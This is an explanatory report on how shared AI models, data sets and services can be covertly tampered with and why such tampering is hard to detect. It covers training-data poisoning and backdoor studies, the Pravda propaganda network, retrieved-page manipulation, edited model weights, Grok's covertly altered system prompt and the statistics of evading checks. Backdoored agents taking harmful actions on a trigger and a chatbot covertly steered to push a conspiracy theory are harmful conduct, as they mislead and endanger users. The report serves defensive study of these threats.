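# Detecting hidden manipulation and data tampering in shared AI systems

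## What shared AI systems are and what counts as tampering

A shared AI system is a model, data set or AI service that many separate users or organisations rely on. Examples include a chatbot with millions of users and a public collection of medical images that a dozen hospitals use to build their own diagnostic software. A finding is any conclusion such a system reports, such as a diagnosis, a summary, an estimate or an answer to a question. Tampering is a deliberate, concealed change to the data, the model or its instructions that alters these findings.

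Cost is a major reason organisations share AI systems. Building a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so few organisations do it and many others build on the result. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a US government classification of attacks on AI, describes how a small number of foundation models, trained on very broad data, typically support a wide range of applications. A flaw in one foundation model can therefore affect all the applications built on it.

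### From training data to an answer

Suppose a pharmacist asks an AI service for the highest safe dose of a drug for a patient with weak kidneys, and the service returns a number of milligrams. This finding is the result of a long series of earlier steps.

The developer first gathers an immense quantity of text and other training data, mostly from the internet, and filters out duplicates and harmful content. The data includes articles about this drug. In pre-training, the developer runs the data through a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. Whenever the network makes a mistake, the training program adjusts the weights slightly. The weights that result, after weeks or months and billions or trillions of examples, determine how the model behaves. In a second stage, post-training, the developer refines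 the model with a smaller and more carefully chosen set of material, including people's ratings of its answers.

A model's weights contain no line that states a drug's dose. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on covert changes to AI models, points out that this differs from ordinary software, which programmers write as explicit instructions. Security tools can flag a changed instruction, but falsified training data becomes part of the model's learned behaviour and leaves no obvious trace there.

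The pharmacist uses the model only through a service from a provider, the organisation that runs the model and sends its answers to users. ChatGPT, for example, is a service that combined GPT-5 and other models with a chat window, web access and content filters. The provider puts a system prompt before every user's message. This is a set of standing instructions, such as to be brief and to follow national prescribing guidance. Many services also search a database or the web for relevant documents and add passages from them to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The model then computes its answer from its weights, the system prompt, the retrieved passages and the question together. Vassilev and colleagues trace many security problems to this step, because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, and a sentence in a retrieved leaflet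 can therefore work as a command.

A wrong dose can come from the training data, the weights, the system prompt or the leaflet, and the pharmacist sees the same wrong number in every case. Data poisoning is tampering with the data an AI system learns from or consults, so it covers both the old article and the leaflet. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a backdoored model might give the right dose for every product except one manufacturer's brand. Such models perform well on standard test samples, as Joysula Rao of IBM warned in the workshop proceedings *Detection and Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks and Anomalies* (2019) from the US National Academies.

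### Tampering, error, bias and drift

Most wrong findings have innocent causes. Someone typing up the leaflet may have misplaced a decimal point, which is an honest error. The trials behind the articles may have enrolled mainly young patients, a bias that makes the dose consistently too high for older ones. *AI Data Security* (2025), published by the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, distinguishes bias from random error, which can distort any one result but balances out on average. Doctors may also now see different patients, or combine the drug with newer medicines, so that the model's training no longer fits the cases it is given. Engineers expect this and call it data drift.

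Tampering usually affects findings much as bias does. It pushes them in a chosen direction, and collecting more data from the same source does not average out the error.

As a rule of thumb, the agencies treat gradual change as a sign of drift and abrupt, dramatic change as a sign of poisoning. This is useful for little more than a first sorting, because drift can be sudden and a patient attacker can move in small steps. One of the agencies' own examples of drift is a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which would show up overnight. A technical check can establish that something differs from what it should be, but seldom whether anyone intended the change. Investigators have to determine that from logs, access records and interviews.

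Tampering also has to be distinguished from legitimate change. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes tampering as "an intentional but unauthorized act resulting in the modification of a system". This definition works for a burglar or a rogue employee but poorly for a provider, which can authorise any change to its own model. Banerjee and Aarne instead write of "secret or unauthorized modifications", which includes changes that a provider authorises but hides. By this definition, a provider that announces it will no longer give drug doses has changed its policy, but one that quietly steers pharmacists towards a sponsor's product has tampered, whoever approved it. Some cases remain hard to classify. Banerjee and Aarne concede that the line between editorial standards and enforced loyalty is already blurred in human organisations, and a provider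 could hide a good deal of steering behind a vague public statement about "balanced answers".

### Integrity

Information security has three classic aims: confidentiality (keeping secrets), availability (keeping the system running) and integrity (keeping data and systems authentic and uncorrupted). Stealing a model's weights breaches confidentiality, and knocking the service offline breaches availability. Tampering breaches integrity, and can do so without leaking anything or interrupting the service.

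Integrity has had less attention than availability or confidentiality. Banerjee and Aarne argue that the market already rewards availability, because an outage immediately costs the provider revenue. Confidentiality has at least attracted a detailed public framework for protecting weights, but they found no equivalent for integrity. Yet *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), a catalogue by Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists twelve types of attack, eight of which can harm integrity. Some of the eight can work through a single doctored input and mislead only the system that receives it, whereas data poisoning and changes to the model itself alter something that every user relies on.

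### What sharing changes

The first consequence is that a single alteration can reach every user of a shared system. A false dose in one pharmacy's reference book puts only that pharmacy's customers at risk, whereas a false dose in a model that thousands of pharmacies consult reaches them all. An attacker also gains more from the same effort when a system has more users. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical scenario, set in 2028, in which a foreign intelligence service stops planting flaws in thousands of separate software projects and instead corrupts one widely used coding model, which then writes the flaws into its customers' software.

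Sharing an AI system also makes it harder to catch mistakes by asking someone else. Suppose three pharmacists consult three separate sources, and each source is wrong about a given dose one time in ten, for unrelated reasons. The chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, and the chance that they all give the same wrong number is smaller still, so their agreement is strong evidence that the dose is right. If all three pharmacists instead ask the same model, which is also wrong one time in ten and gives everyone the same answer, the chance that all three are wrong is one in ten. They may take their matching answers as confirmation, although they have in effect consulted only one source.

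Sources or models are independent when their errors and their exposure to tampering have no common cause. When there is a common cause, errors are likely to be correlated, meaning that several models make mistakes together more often than chance would produce. Different brand names are poor evidence of independence. Two services may run on the same foundation model, or a developer may have trained a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a common cost-saving method called distillation. Even models with no business connection may have learned from the same web pages. The NSA and its partners warn that inaccurate material can compromise the models trained on it and any further models built on those. Independence is a matter of degree, and users often lack the information to judge how independent their sources or models are.

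### Who could tamper, and with what

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers by whether they control the training data, the model itself, the outside documents it reads, or only the questions put to it. Combining these categories with attackers' motives gives a rough picture of who might tamper with a system.

| Who | What they can reach | What they may want | What restrains them |
|---|---|---|---|
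| Outside hackers | Public data and web pages; weights, system prompts and private data only after a break-in | Money, notoriety | Easier profits elsewhere; prosecution |
| Activist, propaganda or extremist groups | Public data sets and the pages that AI services retrieve | Findings that favour their cause | Small budgets and limited skills; for violent groups, military retaliation |
| States | All of the above, plus internal systems through intrusion, recruited staff and suppliers | Military or political advantage, sabotage | Diplomatic costs, sanctions |
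| Insiders | Training data, data filters and weights, within the limits of their job | Ideology, revenge, the aims of a foreign recruiter | Prosecution, internal controls |
| Providers | Every stage, including the system prompt and the choice of which model answers | Lower costs, commercial or political influence | Reputation, law, and what outsiders are able to check |

Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely to attempt an attack on integrity. They rate insiders and terrorist organisations as moderately likely, though they think terrorists are less likely to succeed. They rank criminals who want money well below these groups, reasoning that ransomware and data theft pay better for less work. But they describe one scheme that might be profitable, in which criminals bias the models that financial firms use for analysis, then buy the shares those models favour before the skewed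 recommendations spread through the market. The rankings are based on judgement rather than counts of incidents, and they focus on the most advanced models and US national security. Someone concerned with product recommendations or local politics might well rank the attackers differently.

Outsiders can start with very little money. The NSA and its partners estimate that gaining enough control over many large web data sets to poison them effectively would cost roughly $1,000, and as little as $60 in some cases. But outsiders cannot be sure that their material will survive the developer's filters or have the effect they want, while an insider can study the filters first.

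Providers deserve separate treatment, although Banerjee and Aarne discuss them mainly through their executives, as a kind of insider. Senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review that might expose them. Banerjee and Aarne cite Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests as a precedent for what can happen when power is concentrated and unaccountable. The provider also holds most of the evidence, so a user who suspects the provider of tampering cannot settle the matter by asking it. Banerjee and Aarne also list AI systems with aims of their own, which might interfere with the training of their successors.

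### The vocabulary of detection

How much a checker can find depends partly on access. The pharmacist has black-box access, which means sending inputs and reading outputs without seeing the weights. White-box access means inspecting the weights and the model's internal activity. Anyone can have white-box access to a model if its developer publishes the weights for download, but for most commercial services, only the provider and those it admits have it. Vassilev and colleagues apply the same terms to attackers and add "gray-box" for the many cases in between, such as knowing the weights but not the training data.

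Many checks use anomaly detection, which means flagging data or behaviour that differs from what is expected. Two measures of how well such a check works are its detection rate, the share of tampered cases it flags, and its false alarm rate, the share of untampered cases it flags. Both are needed to judge a check, since one that flags everything has a perfect detection rate but also flags every untampered case.

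When tampering is rare, most of a check's flags can be false alarms even if its detection rate is high and its false alarm rate is low. Suppose 10 documents in a data set of 10,000 have been tampered with, and a check has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. It flags 9 of the 10 tampered documents and about 100 of the 9,990 good ones, so only about one flag in twelve is correct, and someone has to spend time checking the rest. If *p* is the share of tampered cases, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is tiny, this share depends mostly on the false alarm rate.

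"Departs from what is expected" also does not specify where the expectation comes from. Detection requires a baseline for comparison, and there are four main candidates.

Provenance is the record of where data or a model came from and what was done to it. It often includes a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. Comparing a file's current hash with the recorded one reveals any change made since the hash was recorded, but not tampering that happened earlier.

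Developers can also check data against other data on the same question. For example, the NSA and its partners suggest that developers might trust a picture and its caption only when the pair appears on many different websites, since an attacker would then have to corrupt many of them.

Banerjee and Aarne propose that governments buy AI systems from several developers and have staff use each system to check the others' work. These checks need only black-box access, but they depend heavily on the models being independent.

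Finally, the system can be compared with what the provider claims about which model it runs and under what instructions. An inspector with access to the provider's machines can compare the running model's hash with that of the approved version, but an outside user has to judge from the answers.

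## Where findings can be altered, with recorded cases

A wrong dose could enter the pharmacist's answer at four points: the training data, retrieved web pages, the model file and the system prompt. Tampering has been recorded at each of them. In some cases researchers altered their own models to see what would happen, while in others the altered answers reached the public.

### Training data: the 250-document study

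Since most training data comes from the web, anyone who can publish a web page can try to influence what future models learn. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model.

In October 2025, a team from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that this assumption was wrong for at least some kinds of attack. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models learned from proportionally more text. The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data. These documents linked a trigger phrase to random gibberish, so that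 a successfully poisoned model would write normally until the phrase appeared in its input, and then produce gibberish.

The team tested each model on 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and measured how unpredictable its output was. A hundred documents had no reliable effect, but 250 were enough at every model size. The largest model was still affected even though it had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text.

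Two more experiments gave similar results. In one, Souly and colleagues resumed training a half-finished model and taught it to switch from English to German in response to a trigger. In the other, they poisoned the smaller data set used in post-training so that the finished model would comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

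A user who never entered the trigger would have noticed nothing wrong with any of these models. The researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so the study provides evidence about how easy poisoning is but doesn't measure how often anyone would catch it.

The study also does not show that 250 documents could make a model give a slightly wrong dose for one drug. The researchers chose gibberish because it is harmless and easy to measure as soon as pre-training ends. A false dose would have to be fluent, plausible and specific to one product, and the model would have to give it instead of the correct doses found elsewhere in its training data. In its own summary of the study, Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found complex behaviours harder to plant than gibberish, and that the pattern may not hold for models above 13 billion parameters. The researchers did not test whether backdoors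 planted in pre-training survive realistic post-training, but they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German.

### Whether planted behaviour lasts

Two 2026 papers partly answer these open questions. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the pre-training data of models with up to 4 billion parameters. They then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's computer. The planted behaviour was a harmful action the agent would take when it met a trigger.

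The backdoor survived. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned and the more effective of two types of trigger, the largest model took the harmful action at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of the test prompts. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard tests of ability, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

However, this attack used far more poisoned documents than the 250-document study, since 0.1% of the text came to about half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, using the less effective trigger, the share of prompts that produced the harmful action fell from 20% to 1.4%. Even that weak result took ten times as many documents as the gibberish attack needed. The two studies used different models and measures, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the view that attackers need more poisoned documents to instil complex behaviour.

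The other paper tested something closer to the kind of tampering that would falsify a finding. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted text that favoured one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus, and used no trigger. The poisoned models became more likely to prefer the favoured company, but clean post-training removed much of the bias, especially in larger models. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

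Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models retaining the planted behaviour better. This is possibly because post-training includes many ordinary questions that can correct a general bias, while clean post-training data doesn't train a model to unlearn its response to a trigger. If so, a backdoor would outlast a general bias of the same size. Both teams used models far smaller than today's leading ones.

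Graf and colleagues also estimated how much planted text would reach a training set. They simulated the process to avoid tampering with real websites. Only 3.4% of the pages in their sample had a place where outsiders could add text. About 72% of such additions survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of these got past the filters that developers use to remove poor material. Multiplying the three rates (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) gives about 0.13%, so the great majority of an attacker's attempts would fail. Still, 0.13% of a large web collection is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one widely used training set. None of the text placed in online advertisements got through.

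### Sabotage as protest

Some groups want to make AI systems worse in general. In January 2026 the technology news site The Register reported on a campaign called Poison Fountain, which asks website owners to feed faulty material to crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. Futurism, summarising that report, describes the material as code with logic errors and other bugs. Website owners hide links to it in their pages, where crawlers will follow them but human visitors are unlikely to notice them. On their website, the organisers cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about AI and write, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

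The Register's anonymous source claimed that the members work for major US AI companies. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site that also drew on The Register, says there are five members and only some work for such companies. If that is right, at least some members have inside knowledge but are using a method that doesn't require it.

The campaign's effect is unknown. When it began, Futurism noted that few website owners might take part and that AI companies might easily filter out the material. The organisers also announced themselves, which gave developers a reason to look for the material.

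Red Hot Cyber reports that Souly and colleagues' 250-document study was a large part of the inspiration for Poison Fountain, but the study supports the campaign less than its organisers seem to think. The poisoned models failed only when the trigger was present and otherwise wrote normally. Making a model worse at programming in general is a different task, and the campaign's faulty code has to outweigh the effect of a vast amount of working code.

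Poison Fountain is part of a wider movement. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit forum devoted to data poisoning that gained 46,000 followers between January and August 2026. Following a forum takes one click, so this figure is weak evidence of how many people actually poison anything. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of collateral damage. The protesters are targeting the AI industry, but if they succeed, users will be the first to get wrong answers.

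### The Pravda network

Propagandists want AI systems to keep working but repeat particular claims. The case researchers have debated most is the Pravda network. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, it consists of about 150 websites, launched from April 2022 onwards, that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, counted more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. It concluded that the network's main audience was AI systems rather than people, and called the tactic "LLM grooming", after the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots.

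In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from a Moscow-based "news" network. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* adds that 48.2% of the answers identified the claim as disinformation and 18.2% were inconclusive. Sadeghi and Blachez consider the infiltration deliberate, and quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

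Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) came to a very different conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, published in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. The chatbots referred to Pravda sites in 34 answers (8%), nearly all from Copilot, and only four of those 34 used a Pravda page to support a false claim.

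The dispute depends mostly on which questions led to those 34 answers. Three of the 13 questions were about well-known false claims that major news outlets had already debunked. The other ten were narrow. Five came from NewsGuard's own test, and five closely matched obscure Pravda stories, such as those about biological laboratories in Armenia. Almost all the references to Pravda came from the narrow questions. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda sites would turn up across all kinds of questions. They attribute the pattern to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so a chatbot searching the web finds only poor ones.

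They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions or its scoring rules, and describe the questions as obscure and designed to get around safety filters. They add that NewsGuard grouped answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as false. This last criticism seems to conflict with the breakdown in The Decoder, which counts the two separately.

The Harvard researchers call their study preliminary. Thirteen questions in English on a single day cannot support a general rate of 5%, just as NewsGuard's questions cannot support a general rate of 33%. Both figures depend heavily on what each team chose to ask. The providers also had almost seven weeks after NewsGuard's report to block the sites, although nobody has shown that they did.

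The two explanations are more compatible than the argument suggests, because their best evidence addresses different questions: what the network is trying to do (NewsGuard) and when it succeeds (Alyukov and colleagues). Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create a data void on purpose, and a propagandist can do this by inventing an obscure story that no reliable outlet has covered. Their study still gives good reason to doubt that Pravda has changed chatbots' answers on well-covered subjects. It also suggests that ordinary users will rarely see Pravda's claims, since a user has to ask a very specific question on a neglected topic and the chatbot's safeguards then have to fail.

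The largest effects may appear in languages other than English. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) compared how seven AI systems answered questions in a country's own language and in English. Of the citations to a country's own outlets, 16.7% went to state-controlled media when the questions were in the national language and 6.0% when they were in English. Questions in Russian drew 5.3 times as many citations to Russian state media as questions in English. State media can also make up a substantial share of the text available in a language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which describes a collection of 118 million state media articles, puts state media's share of all Uyghur web data at up to 17.8%. Most state media publish openly, so this is bias rather than tampering. But a language with few independent sources has more data voids for a covert network to fill.

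### Has Pravda reached the training data?

The chatbot tests mostly concern pages that chatbots find through web search. It would be more serious if Pravda also influenced the weights of future models, because a provider can block a website in search results immediately but may have to retrain a model to remove what it has learned.

The main evidence comes from DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which many developers take training data. The archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The later figure still equals 0.002% of the roughly 2 billion pages Common Crawl adds each month.

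The 40,000 Pravda pages may not be enough to influence a model, even though 250 documents were enough in Souly and colleagues' study. Those documents all taught the model the same simple response, whereas the Pravda pages cover many stories. Developers may also filter out most of the pages before training.

DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned from Pravda, because the model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on data collected up to December 2023, before most of the Pravda pages existed. The researchers instead tested older propaganda. They gave the model the first sentence of a January 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model continued it almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.

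They could not, however, get the model to reproduce any pages from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of them. A page in the archive may therefore never reach a model's training data, or may leave little trace there. A model that can complete an article also will not necessarily repeat its claims in answer to an ordinary question. DFRLab expects Pravda to "almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, but its tests do not establish this.

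At least one developer has filtered its training data as a precaution. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the model's developers removed websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. They also filtered Russian-language text by topic, reasoning that Russian law suppresses competing views on some subjects and so leaves the state's version over-represented. As far as they knew, nobody had done this before. A list of banned websites only helps against networks that somebody has already identified, and it would not catch falsified research data sets, which come from respectable sources.

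### Retrieved pages

Changing a page that a chatbot will look up is quicker than changing the chatbot's training data. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain tried it in early 2026, after a tip that people were already doing it across the web. He wrote an article on his own website called "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs" and ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that does not exist. Germain says the article took 20 minutes to write and that leading chatbots were repeating its claims less than 24 hours later. The security specialist Bruce Schneier quotes his account in *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026).

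Schneier's title is a little misleading. A provider does not retrain its model overnight, so the chatbots must have found the article through web search and repeated its claims without any change to their weights. If Google or OpenAI had blocked the page, or Germain had taken it down, the false ranking would probably have disappeared from the chatbots' answers soon.

Germain needed no access to any AI company's systems, and he says in an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that his website does not get much traffic. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* reports that Google's data showed practically no searches for hot-dog-eating journalists, which made the topic easy to dominate. This is a data void of the kind that Alyukov and colleagues describe. Germain's test supports their account of how false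 claims get into answers, and also shows that an attacker can exploit the same weakness deliberately and at almost no cost.

People who asked about hot dogs got an ordinary, confident answer, and the story came out only because Germain published it. An advertiser who did the same for a face cream would have good reason to keep quiet. AdNews reports that protest groups once did something similar on a well-known subject, when they got a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into the AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo. Any reader could see that this was false. A wrong dose for a rarely prescribed drug would be much harder to notice, and there may be few other pages to contradict it.

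### Model files

Many organisations download a model trained by someone else and run or adapt it themselves. Whoever supplies the file, or gains access to it on the way, can change the weights directly. The attacker then does not need a planted document to survive filtering and post-training.

In November 2026 Microsoft published two warnings about such tampering within three days. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons, the simple processing units in its network, could plant hidden behaviour in a capable agent. It also reports that advanced AI agents could find the abnormal edits by inspecting the weights, which requires white-box access.

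*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes a risk for companies that build coding agents, which write and run software. These companies often start from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly or fully trained model, and refine it with data sets from other suppliers. If the checkpoint or a data set is poisoned, the finished agent may run an attacker's code on the machines of people who trust the agent but may never have heard of the supplier.

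Priyadarshini (2026) reports in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* that a security researcher poisoned a downloadable model in about an hour for less than $100. The high cost of training a leading model therefore doesn't mean that a copy of it is expensive to corrupt.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, so the user of an altered model would usually notice nothing unusual. The hidden neuron edits and the $100 model are known because the researchers who made the changes wrote about them. These cases are evidence of what an attacker could do, but they don't show how many altered files are already in circulation.

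### Providers and insiders

The provider can change every user's answers at once by editing the system prompt. The best-known cases involve Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X.

Grok's answers, which had listed Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X, suddenly softened in February 2025. xAI later admitted that someone had changed the system prompt to shield the two men from this criticism. Co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without approval, and xAI said the employee had previously worked at OpenAI, a competitor. The company removed the instruction.

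On 14 May 2025, Grok began replying to unrelated questions by bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory that Musk had repeatedly promoted. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists questions about how often HBO had changed its name, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. One user who asked about a picture of a dog got a long answer about killings of white farmers, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). When users objected, Grok produced an apology and often returned immediately to the subject of South Africa.

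Aric Toler, a reporter at the *New York Times*, documented the behaviour first, and journalists at CNBC and Gizmodo confirmed it by asking Grok their own questions. They needed only black-box access. Two days later, xAI stated that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the system prompt, instructing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said that the change broke its internal policies and that the person had bypassed its process for reviewing changes. It did not name the person or say what had happened to them.

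xAI announced three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without a review. And it would set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock, since automated systems had missed these.

People noticed the May change because Grok brought up South African farmers even in conversations about baseball. Whoever wrote the instruction had apparently failed to limit it to relevant questions. If Grok had given the same slanted account only to people who asked about the farmers, each of them would have seen a relevant answer on a disputed topic, and many would have had no reason to suspect an overnight edit. The February change was narrower, but people were watching for it because it affected an answer that had just been in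 the news.

Outsiders still cannot tell whether rogue employees made these changes or the company made them and disowned them once they became embarrassing, and only xAI holds the access logs. Some observers doubt xAI's account because both changes matched Musk's interests or opinions, though an employee who wanted to please Musk might have made them unprompted. From the users' point of view, the changes were tampering in either case.

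Publishing the system prompt makes this kind of tampering harder, but the provider can still change answers in other ways. The Decoder describes tests from April 2025 in which Grok still did not repeat its old criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The company may have trained the model further or changed how it selects among possible answers. A provider can also replace the model without announcing it. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked xAI to be open about these other controls as well.

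## Why small or conditional alterations escape notice

An attacker more careful than whoever edited Grok's instructions in May 2025 can make a change small enough to look like chance, or limit it to inputs that nobody is likely to test. Cryptographers have also proved that an attacker who trains the model can plant backdoors that no practical test would detect.

### Changes that look like chance

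Suppose a public data set holds the records of 10,000 patients who took a certain drug, and the true rate of a side effect is 10%. Even without tampering, the data set would rarely show exactly 10%, because the number of cases varies by chance from one group of patients to another. The standard error, which measures this variation, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a rate *p* in *n* records. Here it is √(0.1 × 0.9/10,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points.

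Now suppose someone changes 50 records from "no side effect" to "side effect". The rate rises by 0.5 points to 10.5%, which is 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 standard errors. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant only above 1.96 standard errors, a threshold that untampered data cross about 5% of the time. A checker who knows that the rate should be 10% would therefore not find 10.5% unusual.

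The attacker still takes a risk, because chance variation can add to the change as well as offset it. Across many such data sets, the tampered rate would cross the threshold about 38% of the time. Detection is harder when the checker has no known rate and must compare against a second data set of the same size. That data set also varies by chance, so the same change amounts to only 1.18 standard errors.

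In a larger data set, an attacker can alter more records unnoticed, but they make up a smaller share of the total and so move the rate less. The most an attacker can alter without crossing the threshold is 1.96 × √(*np*(1 − *p*)), which comes to 58 records out of 10,000 (0.6%) and 588 out of a million (0.06%).

A change of half a percentage point can be enough to alter a finding. If the untampered data happen to show a side-effect rate of 10.2%, well within the normal range, adding 50 false cases raises it to 10.7%, or 2.33 standard errors above the expected 10%. This result is conspicuous, but because it looks like a discovery, researchers may report that the drug causes more side effects than expected.

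Concentrating the changes makes them easier to find. If all 50 altered records belong to a group of 500 patients with weak kidneys, the rate in that group doubles from 10% to 20%, a shift of about 7.5 standard errors. Anyone who examined that group would notice. A checker who doesn't know where to look has to test many groups, and 100 unaltered groups will produce about five false alarms at the usual threshold. A stricter threshold would remove most of those and still catch the real shift, so an attacker is better off spreading the changes out.

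Tampering can go unnoticed when its effects resemble an AI system's ordinary mistakes. In the 2028 scenario that Banerjee and Aarne describe, a corrupted coding model adds security flaws at a rate within the normal range for AI-written software, and its developer takes nine months to discover the tampering. The scenario is invented, but all real coding models write some faulty code, so one more flaw is not evidence of an attack.

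Reading the training data is unlikely to help either. Banerjee and Aarne note that a small amount of poisoned text becomes harder to find by sampling as training sets grow. In the 250-document study, a reviewer who read 10,000 random passages of similar length from the largest model's training data would have had about a 1.6% chance of finding any of the poisoned text.

### Why most alarms are false

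Checkers could respond by lowering the threshold, so that smaller departures raise an alarm, but this also produces more false alarms.

Suppose an archive holds 1,000 data sets, 10 of which someone has tampered with. A check that detects 80% of tampered data sets and wrongly flags 5% of untampered ones would flag 8 of the 10 and about 50 of the other 990. It would miss two tampered data sets, and only about one flag in seven would be correct, so an archive that publicly accused the source of every flagged data set would usually be wrong.

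Catching all 10 tampered data sets would raise the share of flags that are correct to only about one in six, whereas cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to nearly half.

Real checks also miss some alterations. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested a check for companies that receive a modified version of a model they already trust. A program summarises the changes to the weights on one page, and a large language model uses that page to flag versions that appear to do anything suspicious. The backdoor made the modified model write code that sent its web requests to the wrong address. The check flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models (85%) and wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%).

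Those are good results for an experiment in which one model in eight had the backdoor. If only one model in a hundred had it, about 28% of the flags would be correct. This figure is uncertain because 7 false alarms among 320 models are compatible with an underlying false-alarm rate anywhere from about 1% to 4.5%. The share of correct flags could therefore be anywhere from one in six to nearly half.

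A false alarm rate may also apply only to the kind of model on which researchers measured it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a check that set its alarm threshold using clean models trained with one recipe. The researchers then tried it on six clean models, some of them trained differently, and it flagged two that had learned at a quarter of the usual speed. Rescaling the measurements removed both false alarms without losing any of the backdoored models. The researchers could make this correction because they knew the flagged models were clean, which an auditor checking a stranger's model would not know.

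A second check can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. Another check with the same error rates, run on the 58 or so flagged data sets in the archive, would flag about 6 of the 8 tampered ones and only 2 or 3 of the untampered ones, so roughly 70% of the remaining flags would be correct. However, the two checks together would catch only 64% of the tampering. The benefit also disappears if both checks flag data sets for the same innocent oddity, such as a hospital that treats unusually old patients.

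### Ordinary tests rarely contain the trigger

A backdoor can change a model's answers as much as the attacker likes without having to hide in noise, because testing the answers reveals the change only if a test input contains the trigger. As Bulut points out, the defender does not know what the trigger is.

Standard tests of ability did not reveal the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted in agents, and other researchers have had similar results. In *BadEngram* (2026), a clean model answered 87 of 100 factual questions correctly without the trigger, and a backdoored model answered 84. With so few questions, the standard error of each score is more than 3 points, so the gap could easily be chance. *Winter Soldier* (2025) reports no significant difference between poisoned and clean models on seven standard tests.

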